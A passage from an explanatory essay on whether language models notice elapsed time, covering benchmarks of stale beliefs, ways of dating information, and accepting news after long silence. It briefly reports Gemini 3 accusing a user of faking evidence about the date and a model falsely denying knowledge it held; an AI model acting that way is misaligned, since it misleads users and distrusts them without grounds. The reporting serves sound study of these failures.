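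The estimates should be more accurate than a simple rule that adds ten months to the cutoff. They should also be calibrated, so that ranges the model considers 80 per cent likely to contain the true date do contain it about 80 per cent of the time. If the trained model did better than the rule only when a request contained clues, it would have learned to use them. If it never did better, developers could write the rule into its instructions instead.

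The test should also check whether the model applies its estimate of the date to its other beliefs. A model that estimates the year as 2028 but still states with certainty that the prime minister of 2026 is in office has learned only to answer questions about the date.

Developers already have some of the data needed, because they log how many requests each model receives in each month after release. If they published those monthly shares, anyone could replace the assumption of even use with the real pattern and recalculate the average.

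## Whether knowing the date changes what an agent does

A vehicle with a working clock can calculate that its harbour report is thirty days old and still set off as if the report had arrived that morning. Language models often make this kind of mistake. Van Adrichem and colleagues' tests of stated years and verb tenses involved no decisions, but other experiments from 2025 and 2026 tell models the time and measure how they use it.

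### TicToc: when to look something up again

Suppose an assistant looks up a share price at 10 a.m., and three hours later the user asks what a hundred shares would cost. If the assistant multiplies the morning price by a hundred, it relies too much on an old result. The opposite mistake is to check needlessly, such as by looking up the radius of the Earth again after three hours. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, trace both errors to *temporal blindness*, an agent's failure to account for the real time that has passed between messages.

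The TicToc dataset, first posted in October 2025, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules to stock prices and intensive-care monitors. GPT-4o wrote the conversations from hand-written examples, and the dataset's creators then removed faulty ones. Each conversation ends with a question that the assistant could answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool again. Each has three versions, which differ only in the time before that last question. The gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours in the fastest-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months in the slowest.

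At least five people judged whether the assistant should call the tool in each version. The team kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the judges had a clear preference. A model's score is the average of how often it calls the tool when the judges wanted it to and how often it refrains when they didn't. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50, the same as tossing a coin.

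Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55 per cent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 per cent. Most models just called the tool more often, whether or not people wanted them to. If a model starts calling the tool in 50 per cent of the cases where people want a call, up from 30, but also in 40 per cent of the cases where they don't, up from 20, its score stays at 55 per cent because the extra unwanted calls cancel out the extra wanted ones.

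When the team wrote the elapsed time beside the timestamp, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and the rest gained at most 4 points. Subtracting one timestamp from another was therefore not the main difficulty. The models called the tool more often in conversations with more messages, even when the elapsed time was similar, although a conversation with many messages may take only five minutes.

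The Qwen3 models' written reasoning suggests that they seldom considered time. Fewer than 4 per cent of the traces contained a timestamp, and at most 16 per cent contained any word about time. The models also sometimes acted against the decision in their reasoning. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 61 per cent of the needless calls came after the model had written that no call was necessary, compared with below 8 per cent in the models with 8 billion parameters or more.

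A one-line reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Further training worked much better. Five models trained to prefer the choices people had made in 50 scenarios all improved greatly on the other 26. The largest of the five had only 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the same training would help a leading model.

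The score also measures agreement with people, who may not have chosen the best action. The right choice under the act-or-wait rule depends on the resources a check uses and the harm a mistake would do, and the judges had to guess both. Keeping only the clear cases reduces this problem, because few plausible estimates would justify looking up the Earth's radius twice.

### An appointment that has already passed

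In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user returns to an old conversation. In one case, a user books a health check for 6 May. The assistant's notes include the time, instructions to fast beforehand, and the user's plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow. Later, the user asks how to plan the evening. The notes and the question stay the same, and only the simulated time changes.

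On 5 May the assistant should help the user prepare for the appointment. On 5 June it should treat the appointment as past but not assume that the user went, because nothing in the notes shows whether they did.

The team told five models the time in five different ways and collected 940 responses. The table covers four of these ways and shows how many responses still treated the appointment as upcoming 30 or 120 days after its date.

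| Model | Model must consult a clock | Request includes the date | Clock reading already supplied | Note states that the date has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
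| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |

Each of the first four models in the table answered at least 69 of 70 simple date questions correctly. They also consulted the clock mostly when they needed the time, doing so in 157 of 168 responses when the request left out the date and in 30 of 168 when it included the date.

Those four models also show their reasoning. They gave 346 responses after the appointment date without being told in a note that it had passed. In 342 of these, they acknowledged in their reasoning that it had, but in 116 of the 346 they still prepared the user for the appointment. On 5 June, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that 6 May was a month ago, then advised the user to write down the appointment details, go to bed early and try again tomorrow.

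DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B produced 111 of the 116 cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none in 84 responses, so even one developer's models do not all show the failure.

Stating that the date had passed cut the error from 73 to 0 of 123 matched cases. Su and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is working out how the two dates relate, but the models had nearly always done this in their reasoning already. In the remaining condition, the user asked for advice as of a named date without stating that the appointment had passed, and none of the 69 answers for a date after the appointment made the error. The models apparently needed a sign that the date was relevant to the question more than they needed help with the calculation.

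The results for qwen3-vl-plus also suggest that calculation isn't the main problem. It wrongly answered 13 of 14 questions about whether a date had passed, and it never consulted the clock after an appointment, but it made no errors when it was shown the clock reading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered all 14 questions correctly, yet erred in 27 of 38 cases with the same help. A model's score on questions about dates is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will act on them.

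The explicit statement caused a different problem. Of 189 answers written with it, 102 used words associated with completion, as if the user had attended. The count overstates the error because it comes from a word list that also catches hedged phrases such as "if you have finished". Still, an assistant that assumes a medical check went ahead could mislead someone who missed it.

A longer gap led to more errors in one condition. When the team supplied the clock reading, the model treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 answers after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120. When the model had to consult a clock, the change was small, from 34 to 35 of 55. When the request included the date, the count rose from 11 to 19 of 62, which could have been chance. The right advice is the same at 30 and 120 days, so a model that used the date properly would do equally well at both.

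A language model did the scoring, though a second one from another developer agreed with it on 366 of 379 labels for this error. Random variation is a larger concern, because when the team repeated 48 of the cases, the label stayed the same in only 35. The tasks were invented, all in Chinese, and ended with the same question about tonight. The notes also contained a plan for "tonight", which probably made the mistake more likely, so the error rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

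### Memories that later news has overturned

In the appointment test, only the clock indicates that anything has changed. The benchmark *STALE* covers conversations in which newer evidence overturns an older statement, but nobody points this out. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. A good assistant should stop recommending cycling routes.

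*STALE* has 400 such scenarios, each set within a long conversation history. In half of them, the news concerns the same fact as the old statement, such as a new lease in another city. In the other half, as with the broken leg, the news affects the old fact indirectly. The benchmark tests each scenario with a direct question ("does the user still commute by cycling?"), a request that wrongly assumes the old fact still holds ("since the user rides a bike every day…"), and an ordinary request that mentions neither the old fact nor the news, such as one for a commuting plan. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, with the same-fact scenarios before the indirect ones.

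| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92 / 69 | 30 / 9.5 | 91 / 89 |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30 / 14 | 0 / 0 | 78 / 75 |
| Ordinary request | 71 / 55 | 11 / 1.5 | 32 / 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best unaided model, scoring 55.2 per cent overall. It recognised most of the changes when asked, but usually went along with a user who spoke as if nothing had changed. Users often speak that way, because people rarely mention assumptions they don't know are wrong.

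LightMem, a system that stores and retrieves memories for a model, found the newer evidence for 77.5 per cent of the requests that assumed the old fact, but the model still gave the wrong response in 99 per cent of those cases. LightMem had kept both the old and new memories without determining which was current.

When new information arrives, CUPMEM, the remedy proposed with the benchmark, decides whether to keep, replace or retire each affected memory, or to mark the current state as unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. However, most of the gain came from rejecting old facts, and on ordinary requests GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without it.

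Models do much better when they get the news in a separate notice about a decision, as in the test by Merimi and colleagues.

### Feeding the time to a model directly

If models overlook a timestamp in the text, a developer might put the time into their internal calculations instead. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tried this with a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters. They converted the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers, made up of sine and cosine waves at 15 timescales and a logarithm. They then used these numbers to adjust the model's internal activity h at 35 points:

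h′ = h + α(γh + β)

Here γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and α is a learned setting that starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. The team trained only the added weights, about 0.3 per cent of the total.

The model then had to choose one of four actions. If the prompt involved a saved file that expires after an hour, for example, the right choice was to reuse the file before the hour was up and fetch a new one after that.

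| Information about elapsed time | Trained on the task? | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 37.3% |
| In the prompt | No | 37.4% |
| None | Yes | 55.1% |
| In the model's internal activity | Yes | 93.1% |
| In the prompt | Yes | 98.9% |

A timestamp in the prompt didn't help the model before training, but the model used it almost perfectly afterwards, so it had needed practice in using the time rather than access to it. This result and the gains from further training on TicToc suggest that developers can correct much of temporal blindness by training on suitable examples. They don't show how well the skill would carry over to other kinds of rules. The internal method scored only 50.7 per cent on a kind of rule that had appeared in training only in combination with others.

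When the team supplied a wrong time, the trained model usually chose the action that would have been right at that time. When the prompt and the internal signal conflicted, it followed the internal signal about nine times in ten, and it had no way to report the conflict. A model that learns to use the time well is therefore as vulnerable to a faulty clock as the underwater vehicle is.

A few lines of ordinary code would answer all of these questions correctly, and Siavoshian and colleagues recommend code for simple expiry checks. The software around a model could compare the dates and add a sentence such as "this appointment's date has passed; the outcome is unknown". In the appointment test, an explicit note that the date had passed, without the part about the outcome, eliminated preparation for past events in all five models. This approach works only for facts with a known expiry date.

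### Why a model states the date and then ignores it

Su and colleagues suggest three mechanisms but did not test them separately. The model may read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as if they referred to the present. Its training to be helpful may push it towards a concrete plan, and the old checklist is the most concrete thing available. Or it may check the clock routinely without using the reading in its answer.

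Habit can't be the whole explanation, because the error persisted when the team supplied the reading and the models discussed it in their reasoning. To separate the other two explanations, researchers could replace "tonight" in the notes with a date in some cases and remove the checklist in others, then see which change reduces the error more.

The problem may also have little to do with time. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that judged five search results in a row useless and kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to stop and answer on only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

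*Experience Rot* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that had done a task before. They often copied their earlier instruction to a tool even after the tool had changed. One agent noticed that the current documentation no longer listed a field but used it anyway, because "The tool accepted duration_minutes before". Another model, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked the result after every change it made and nearly always recovered. Checking the final answer against the date might catch some temporal errors in the same way.

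A model's written reasoning may not determine its answer. If so, partly separate processes produce its statement that a date has passed and its advice to prepare for that date, and training it to mention the date more often wouldn't necessarily improve the advice.

It is unclear whether larger models will outgrow the problem. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) found that models often recalled a correct fact but tied it to the wrong period as a conversation went on, and larger models were no more reliable. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made the error in the appointment test.

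### Results on stronger models

Neither TicToc nor the appointment test included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.1, all released in 2026. Other tests of strong models have had mixed results.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models that could search the web, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one set-up, the instructions gave the model the date and its training cutoff, and told it to search before answering anything time-sensitive. One request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a book on programming languages. Tony Hoare was an obvious choice, but he had died on 5 March 2026, after the models' cutoffs.

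When the researchers asked directly whether a person was alive, the models nearly always found out. When a request only implied the question, they often didn't check. With little reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 avoided recommending a dead person in 35.5 per cent of cases and Opus 4.7 in 26.5 per cent. With high effort, these figures rose to 94.5 and 60.0 per cent. In most of the failures, none of the model's searches could have revealed the death. Almost all of the improvement came from the models searching for things they had taken for granted with little effort.

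These failure rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers kept only requests for which the model had named the person in all three attempts without search. Every version of the experiment also included the date, so it doesn't measure how much the date helped.

The models checked more often whether someone still held an office than whether someone was still alive. This roughly matches the second view, since officeholders change more often. But Phukan and colleagues point out that a rare change can still ruin an answer, so a model should also consider how much depends on each assumption, which is consistent with the act-or-wait rule.

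*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether newer models could work for a requested length of time with a clock available. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 per cent and Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. When the requested time was sixteen times longer, Astra worked about twelve times longer and Fable less than twice as long.

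Astra's result shows that a current model can use a clock to control its behaviour over several hours. Fable's result is weaker evidence that a model is unaware of time than it looks, because Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. Asking for the longest time raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks, so stopping early was often sensible. Some of Astra's runs that ended on time had finished the work early and then slept until the time was up. Managing one's own working time is also a different skill from doubting an old report.

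The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the model. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated household in which conditions change and the model must time its actions. Claude Opus 5 scored 93.6 per cent on it with one connecting program and 45.1 per cent with another. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.1 and 92.4 per cent with the two programs tried. A poor result may therefore reflect how the software presents the time, and a good result may not carry over to a different product.

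### What would show that the gap has closed

For the most convincing evidence, researchers would give the strongest models the same records at several elapsed times, state the date in a single line, and make requests that never mention it. They would also ask the models about each change directly. *Before You Continue* (2026) does this for safety advice, comparing direct questions about time with requests where the relevant time appears only earlier in the conversation. The gap between knowing and acting would be closed if models acted correctly about as often as they answered the direct questions correctly.

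They would have to do so in both directions. A model that rechecked everything would never rely on an old price, but it would also recheck fixed facts, such as the Earth's radius, every three hours. On TicToc, a natural target is one human judge's score against the others. The model should also treat the outcome of a past event as unknown unless it has evidence.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no failures in 84 responses, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. Even if the responses were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 3.5 per cent would achieve this result about one time in twenty. The responses are not fully independent, because the same few kinds of appointment recur. Researchers would need about 300 separate cases without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

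Those cases should come from real conversations and include kinds of facts that the model's training on elapsed time didn't cover, and people should check the scores. Some cases should also give the model the wrong date. If the instructions say it is March and the user attaches a receipt from June of the same year, a model that really uses the date should notice the conflict and ask which is right.

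## How to mark the age of a belief

Even an agent that uses dates well can't do so when the reports it receives have none. Suppose our vehicle meets another vessel on 7 June and sends it the bare message "the harbour is open", based on a notice that the harbour master wrote on 1 May and the operators passed on a week later. A more useful message would be:

> The harbour was open on 1 May, according to a notice from the harbour master that our operators relayed on 8 May. We have not checked since. Harbours like this close about once in every 100 days they are open. Disregard this report after a severe storm or a later notice from the harbour master.

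### What each part of the mark is for

The crew can work out from the date of observation that the belief is 37 days old. In a message that others may store, a date such as "1 May" is safer than an age, because "37 days old" will be wrong tomorrow. It also has to be the harbour master's date, not the date the vehicle received the news.

Naming the source lets the crew know whom to ask and keeps them from counting the same evidence twice. If three vessels report that the harbour is open, but all are repeating one notice, the crew has only one piece of evidence.

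The crew can use the closing rate to calculate a probability from the age. The probability is 0.69 when they read the message, and 0.61 if they need another twelve days to reach the harbour. If the vehicle had sent only its own figure of 0.69, the crew could not have adjusted it for the voyage or replaced the rate with a better one from local knowledge.

The last part covers events that an average rate leaves out. For example, a crew that went through a severe storm on 3 June should ignore the 0.61 and look for news. Merimi and colleagues use watch conditions in the same way for decisions.

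### Circles, semicircles and squares on a chart

Navigators use a few pencil marks to show the age and origin of a belief. The conventions below come from *Dead Reckoning*, a chapter of a navigation manual. A *line of position* is a line on which the ship must lie, such as a bearing to a lighthouse.

| Position | How the navigator gets it | Symbol | Time label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Two or more lines of position that cross | Small circle | Horizontal |
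| Dead-reckoned position | The last fix, plus the ordered course and speed | Semicircle | Diagonal |
| Estimated position | The dead-reckoned position, corrected for current, wind and steering error | Small square | Horizontal |

Suppose a navigator fixes a ship's position at 0800 and marks it on the chart with a circle labelled 0800. The ship steams at 15 knots, so the navigator draws a line from the circle along the ordered course and marks a point 15 nautical miles along it with a semicircle labelled 0900. The semicircle shows where the ship should be at 0900, though nobody has observed it there. A reader can find the age of the belief by following the line back to the last circle. Without the symbol, the 0900 point could be either a measurement or a calculation, so navigators label each point as soon as they plot it.

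When a ship goes a long time without a fix, as submarines often do, the navigator also needs to mark the growing uncertainty in its position. The navigator draws a circle around the fix whose radius is the instrument's error, say half a nautical mile. If current, wind and steering could together put the ship off by 2 miles an hour, the radius is 2.5 miles after one hour, 4.5 after two and 12.5 after six. The navigator then draws two lines touching the edges of the circles to enclose everywhere the ship might be, and checks that area for rocks and shoals.

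This method assumes that every error pushes the ship the same way, whereas a Kalman filter lets independent errors partly cancel. The circles are therefore larger than the likely error, which suits a navigator trying to avoid a rock. When they cover too much of the chart to be useful, the manual advises getting a new fix by any available means.

### When a fact was true and when someone recorded it

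A harbour can close days before its users hear about it, so each record needs more than one date. Database designers distinguish *valid time*, the period in which a fact held in the world, from *recorded time*, the period in which the database contained a given version of that fact. If a storm closes the harbour on 20 May and the operators learn of it on 24 May, their database then has three rows.

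| Status | True from | True until | Recorded on | Replaced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 May | No end known | 8 May | 24 May |
| Open | 1 May | 20 May | 24 May | Still current |
| Closed | 20 May | No end known | 24 May | Still current |

The operators keep the replaced row. If somebody later asks why they let a vessel sail for the harbour on 22 May, the current rows show that the harbour was closed that day, and the replaced row shows that the operators still believed it was open. They can also look up what the database contained on 8 May, when they last sent the vehicle news, to find out what the vehicle still believes.

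Neither kind of time gives the age of a belief. If the harbour master had confirmed on 15 May that the harbour was still open, the operators' belief would have become two weeks younger, but no entry would have needed to change. A row with no end date also amounts to the first view, because the database keeps returning "open" until somebody closes the row. Designers who want an agent to discount old facts need another column for the date of the last check.

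### What a web cache sends with an old copy

Web caches have more detailed rules than either. A cache keeps copies of web pages so that a browser doesn't have to fetch each page from its *origin server* every time. *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke) sets out the current internet standard. A cache that reuses a copy without checking it must send an *age*, the estimated number of seconds since the origin server generated or last confirmed the page. The server can also set a *freshness lifetime*. A copy older than that counts as stale, even if the page hasn't changed.

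Each cache adds the time it spent waiting for and holding a copy to the age the copy arrived with. Suppose one cache requests a page from another, waits 4 seconds for a copy with an age of 100 seconds, and keeps it for 200 seconds. It must then send the copy on with an age of 304 seconds. Counting the whole wait can make the copy look slightly too old, but never too new. Under this rule, our harbour notice would have reached the vehicle with an age of seven days.

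If the server sets no lifetime, the cache may estimate one. A typical choice is 10 per cent of the time since the page last changed, so a page unchanged for 100 days counts as fresh for 10 days. This rule agrees well with the earlier formula for an uncertain rate. If one change has occurred in β days, the chance of no further change in the next β/10 days is 1/1.1, or 0.91, whatever β is. A cache without a clock can't use any of these rules, so it has to check with the server before every use.

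A cache may send a stale copy only when it can't reach the server or when the server or the user has allowed it. In an example from *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010), a copy is fresh for 600 seconds and remains usable for another 1,200 if the server returns an error.

| Age of the copy | Server working | Server failing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 600 seconds | Cache sends the copy | Cache sends the copy |
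| 600 to 1,800 seconds | Cache checks with the server first | Cache sends the stale copy with its age |
| Over 1,800 seconds | Cache checks with the server first | Cache passes on the error |

A second kind of permission lets the cache send a stale copy at once while it checks for a newer one in the background. In Nottingham's example, the cache may do this for up to 30 seconds. The server can also forbid stale copies, and a disconnected cache must then return an error. Fielding and colleagues reserve that setting for pages where an unchecked copy could cause incorrect operation, such as a financial transaction that silently fails.

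Operators could send the vehicle the same pair of numbers, in an instruction such as "Treat this as current for ten days, and for thirty more if you can't reach us." People who know the harbour and the consequences of a mistake would then have made the decision in advance, and the vehicle wouldn't have to calculate the numbers itself.

### What developers instruct models to say

A developer can give one cutoff for everything a model knows, but the model has to mark the age of individual answers itself. Anthropic's apps start each conversation with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that includes the current date, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The 9 November prompt in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page from the Indonesian edition of Anthropic's documentation, gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. Under this prompt, the model should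 answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today. Asked about a current officeholder, it should give the latest name it has, note that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. If a user mentions an event after the cutoff and the model can't look it up, the model should neither confirm nor deny that it happened.

The prompt leaves a lot to Claude's judgement. Claude should mention its cutoff only when relevant and keep caveats brief, but also flag any knowledge that "could be superseded", which includes most facts about the world.

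The same prompt contains a well-marked belief. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. In the prompt, Anthropic gives the dates, links to its statement and notes that Claude knows of these events only from this notice, because they happened after its training data ended. It adds that things may have changed since and that Claude should look for newer information when it can search. The notice lacks only two of the four parts of a full mark, the belief's usual lifetime and the events that would overturn it.

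Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 goes further on individual claims. If the model can't verify a specific figure, name or fact, it should say so in the answer, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know.

Developers sometimes correct a model's outdated belief by hand, which helps only with changes they have noticed. The software developer Simon Willison reports that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and gave the date of his inauguration, because the model would otherwise deny that he was president. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extended to January 2026.

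Anthropic publishes one version of these prompts, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The prompts don't apply to companies that build their own products on its models, so those companies have to supply the date and write the rules themselves.

### Whether models know which answers need a mark

An instruction to flag outdated knowledge works only if the model can identify what is outdated. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares models' actual knowledge of each quarter with the knowledge they claimed when given no date. GPT-5's actual and claimed knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge up to the first quarter of 2023, and its developer's stated cutoff was December 2023. GPT-5 also understated its knowledge of one set of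 facts, answering 76 per cent correctly but claiming to know only 38 per cent.

A model can also mislead when it denies having information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onwards. When its instructions gave November 2023 as its cutoff, it produced information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, which the governments had announced only a week beforehand. An answer that began "as of October 2023" would have dated the model's information too early.

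A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which facts have changed. Elbadry and colleagues scored facts using several signals from inside the models. Given one changed and one unchanged fact picked at random, the uncertainty score ranks the changed one as more doubtful only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Their classifier for outdated facts ranks the pair correctly 99 per cent of the time. Developers could therefore use such a signal to decide which answers to mark, but they would have to build it in.

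Tests of models' stated confidence may not settle the matter either. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) leaves out claims whose truth changes over time, so a model could do well on its tests and still be too confident that last year's prime minister is in office.

Some models seldom mention their cutoff. In *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for checking Chinese misinformation, models acknowledged it in fewer than 30 per cent of cases on average, though one of them, Yi-large, did so in over 95 per cent. Those models are old now, but the gap suggests that how often a model mentions its cutoff depends on how developers train it.

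### Marking everything or only what matters

Some people want a date on every claim that can change. Their best argument is that a missing date is ambiguous. Fielding and colleagues point out that a web page without an age may not have come straight from its server. If a model dates only some of its claims, readers may likewise assume that the rest are current. A navigator, by contrast, marks every point on a chart with a symbol and a time, so an unmarked point is obviously a mistake. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly gives a model no credit for caution if it gives an answer that can change substantially with time and includes no disclaimer about its cutoff.

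Others argue against marking every claim, because people stop reading warnings they see constantly. Suppose an answer contains twenty claims and two are probably out of date. If all twenty carry a warning, eighteen of the warnings are useless, and a reader who has learned this will skip the two that matter. On this view, only fast-changing or high-stakes claims should carry a warning.

The evidence for this is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short texts on finance, medicine and AI that had a disclaimer in plain type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect on how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them, and some took it as a sign of honesty that made the AI more trustworthy. But people gave an average influence rating of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't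 have measured exactly what it was meant to. The disclaimers were also identical for every text on the same subject. A date that differs from claim to claim contains information that a stock sentence doesn't, and people may be slower to learn to ignore it.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares ways of showing how reliable a chatbot's answer is. Before people learned whether an answer was right, they trusted it most with a confidence label and least with a confidence percentage, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. They trusted correct answers more than incorrect ones by about 0.08 standard deviations. The format of a mark can therefore affect trust at least as much as whether the answer is correct, although both effects are tiny and the study didn't test dates.

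Under Nottingham's 2010 rules, web caches were supposed to label a stale copy with both a warning and its age. The current standard keeps the age but drops the warning, because caches rarely added it and users rarely saw it. This suggests that a number a program can calculate with is more useful than a general caution, though it isn't evidence of warning fatigue, which doesn't affect software.

Designers can resolve much of the dispute by deciding separately whether to store a mark and whether to show it. An agent can store a full mark with every belief and pass it to other machines, since only human readers lose patience with full marks. Models may need the conclusion spelled out as well as the dates, since the note that worked in Su and colleagues' appointment test gave the current date, the date of the event and whether the event had passed.

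The software could show people a mark when the expected loss from an outdated claim exceeds some threshold. This expected loss is (1 − p)L, where p is the probability that the claim is still true and L is the loss if it isn't. If the threshold is 1, a trivia answer with a 5 per cent chance of having changed and a loss of 2 needs no mark, because its expected loss is 0.1. Drug advice with a 2 per cent chance of having changed and a loss of 1,000 has an expected loss of 20, so it needs a mark. The weak point is the estimate of p, since even Elbadry and colleagues' classifier missed more than a third of the outdated facts when it could flag only a fifth of the answers.

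A randomised trial could decide between the two sides. Researchers would give each person one of four versions of an assistant for several weeks: one with no marks, one with a single general disclaimer, one with a date on every changeable claim, and one with dates only on claims that change fast or matter a lot. They would pay people for correct decisions, charge them a little for each check, and include facts that had changed since the model's cutoff. With one decision per person, about 350 people per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in how often people check an outdated claim.

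If dates on everything helped in the first week but not in the last, the worry about fatigue would be right. The researchers should also look at the outdated claims that the selective version left unmarked. If people who saw that version checked those claims less often than people who saw no marks at all, partial marking would be giving them false reassurance.

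## What to believe when contact resumes

Even a well-marked message helps only if the agent treats it correctly. When the vehicle receives a message after thirty days without contact, it can dismiss true news as a trick and carry on with a plan its operators have abandoned, or it can accept false news and follow a stranger's instructions. Precautions against one mistake usually make the other more likely.

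British intelligence made the second mistake during the Second World War. In March 1942 German counter-intelligence captured Huub Lauwers, a radio operator working for Britain in the Netherlands, and forced him to keep transmitting. He left out the security check that was supposed to show he was free, but London ignored the omission and went on treating his messages as genuine. Over the next year or so the Germans used captured radios to arrange parachute drops, and caught about fifty agents.

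### Hiroo Onoda's 29 years

Hiroo Onoda made the first mistake. In December 1944, the Japanese army sent him to wage guerrilla war on Lubang, a small island in the Philippines. He had trained in secret warfare and expected the enemy to use deception. His superiors forbade him to take his own life and promised to come back for him, even if it took years. After American troops landed in 1945, he withdrew to the hills with three other soldiers.

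According to Hiroo Onoda's memoir, *No Surrender* (1974), he and his companions found a leaflet in October 1945 stating that the war had ended on 15 August. Someone had shot at them a few days earlier, so they decided it was a trick. Aircraft then dropped a surrender order in the name of General Yamashita, the Japanese commander in the Philippines. The men studied its wording and concluded that it was forged. In 1952 they dismissed letters and photographs from their families. When Onoda's brother called to him through a loudspeaker in 1959, Onoda thought it was an impersonator. He also thought the newspapers that searchers left behind had been doctored.

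Meanwhile, the group's raids killed about thirty islanders. One of the four soldiers left in 1949 and surrendered. Two others died in gunfights, the second in October 1972.

In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, went to Lubang to look for Onoda and found him. Onoda was willing to talk because Suzuki was wearing thick woollen socks with sandals, which Onoda thought no islander would do. He told Suzuki that he would stop only on orders from a superior. Suzuki took photographs home, and the Japanese government found Onoda's former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller. On 9 March Taniguchi met Onoda on Lubang and read him an order ending his mission. Onoda waited for the major to whisper his real orders afterwards, and unloaded his rifle when none came.

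The leaflets were accurate, but Onoda thought the enemy could have produced any of them, so he considered them about as likely to appear whether or not the war was over. He finally accepted an order from Taniguchi, a man he knew, because he thought the enemy could not fake it. The order had no legal force, because Japan had dissolved its army in 1945 and Taniguchi was a civilian.

Onoda's rule for accepting orders also depended on Taniguchi staying alive, since nobody else could have met it in quite the same way. Operators who expect a long silence should therefore name a successor, or agree on a second way to confirm that a mission is over.

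### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before its release. In a post reproduced in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he says the model refused to believe that the year was 2025 and "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

Karpathy showed Gemini 3 articles and images from 2025. The model accused him of making them with generative AI and listed supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries and image search thumbnails. Karpathy realised he had not turned on its search tool. Once he did, the model searched the internet and accepted the date. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), it apologised and remarked on news it had missed, including the Philadelphia Eagles' win over the Kansas City Chiefs.

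This is one person's account of one conversation, and Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the user's claim conflicted with the developer's. But users had reported similar behaviour in the previous model. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes sharing a picture from a security camera, which the model treated as showing the wrong year. The user played along and eventually got the model to accept that the present was April 2024 and that he was sending it information from the future, a story that fitted all the evidence without changing the model's date.

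Search results are stronger evidence than text a user pastes, even if the pages the model found for itself contained much the same information as the articles Karpathy pasted. A user can choose or invent what he pastes, but he could fake search results only if he also controlled the search tool. Taniguchi's visit was stronger evidence than a leaflet for the same reason.

### How the starting assumption decides the matter

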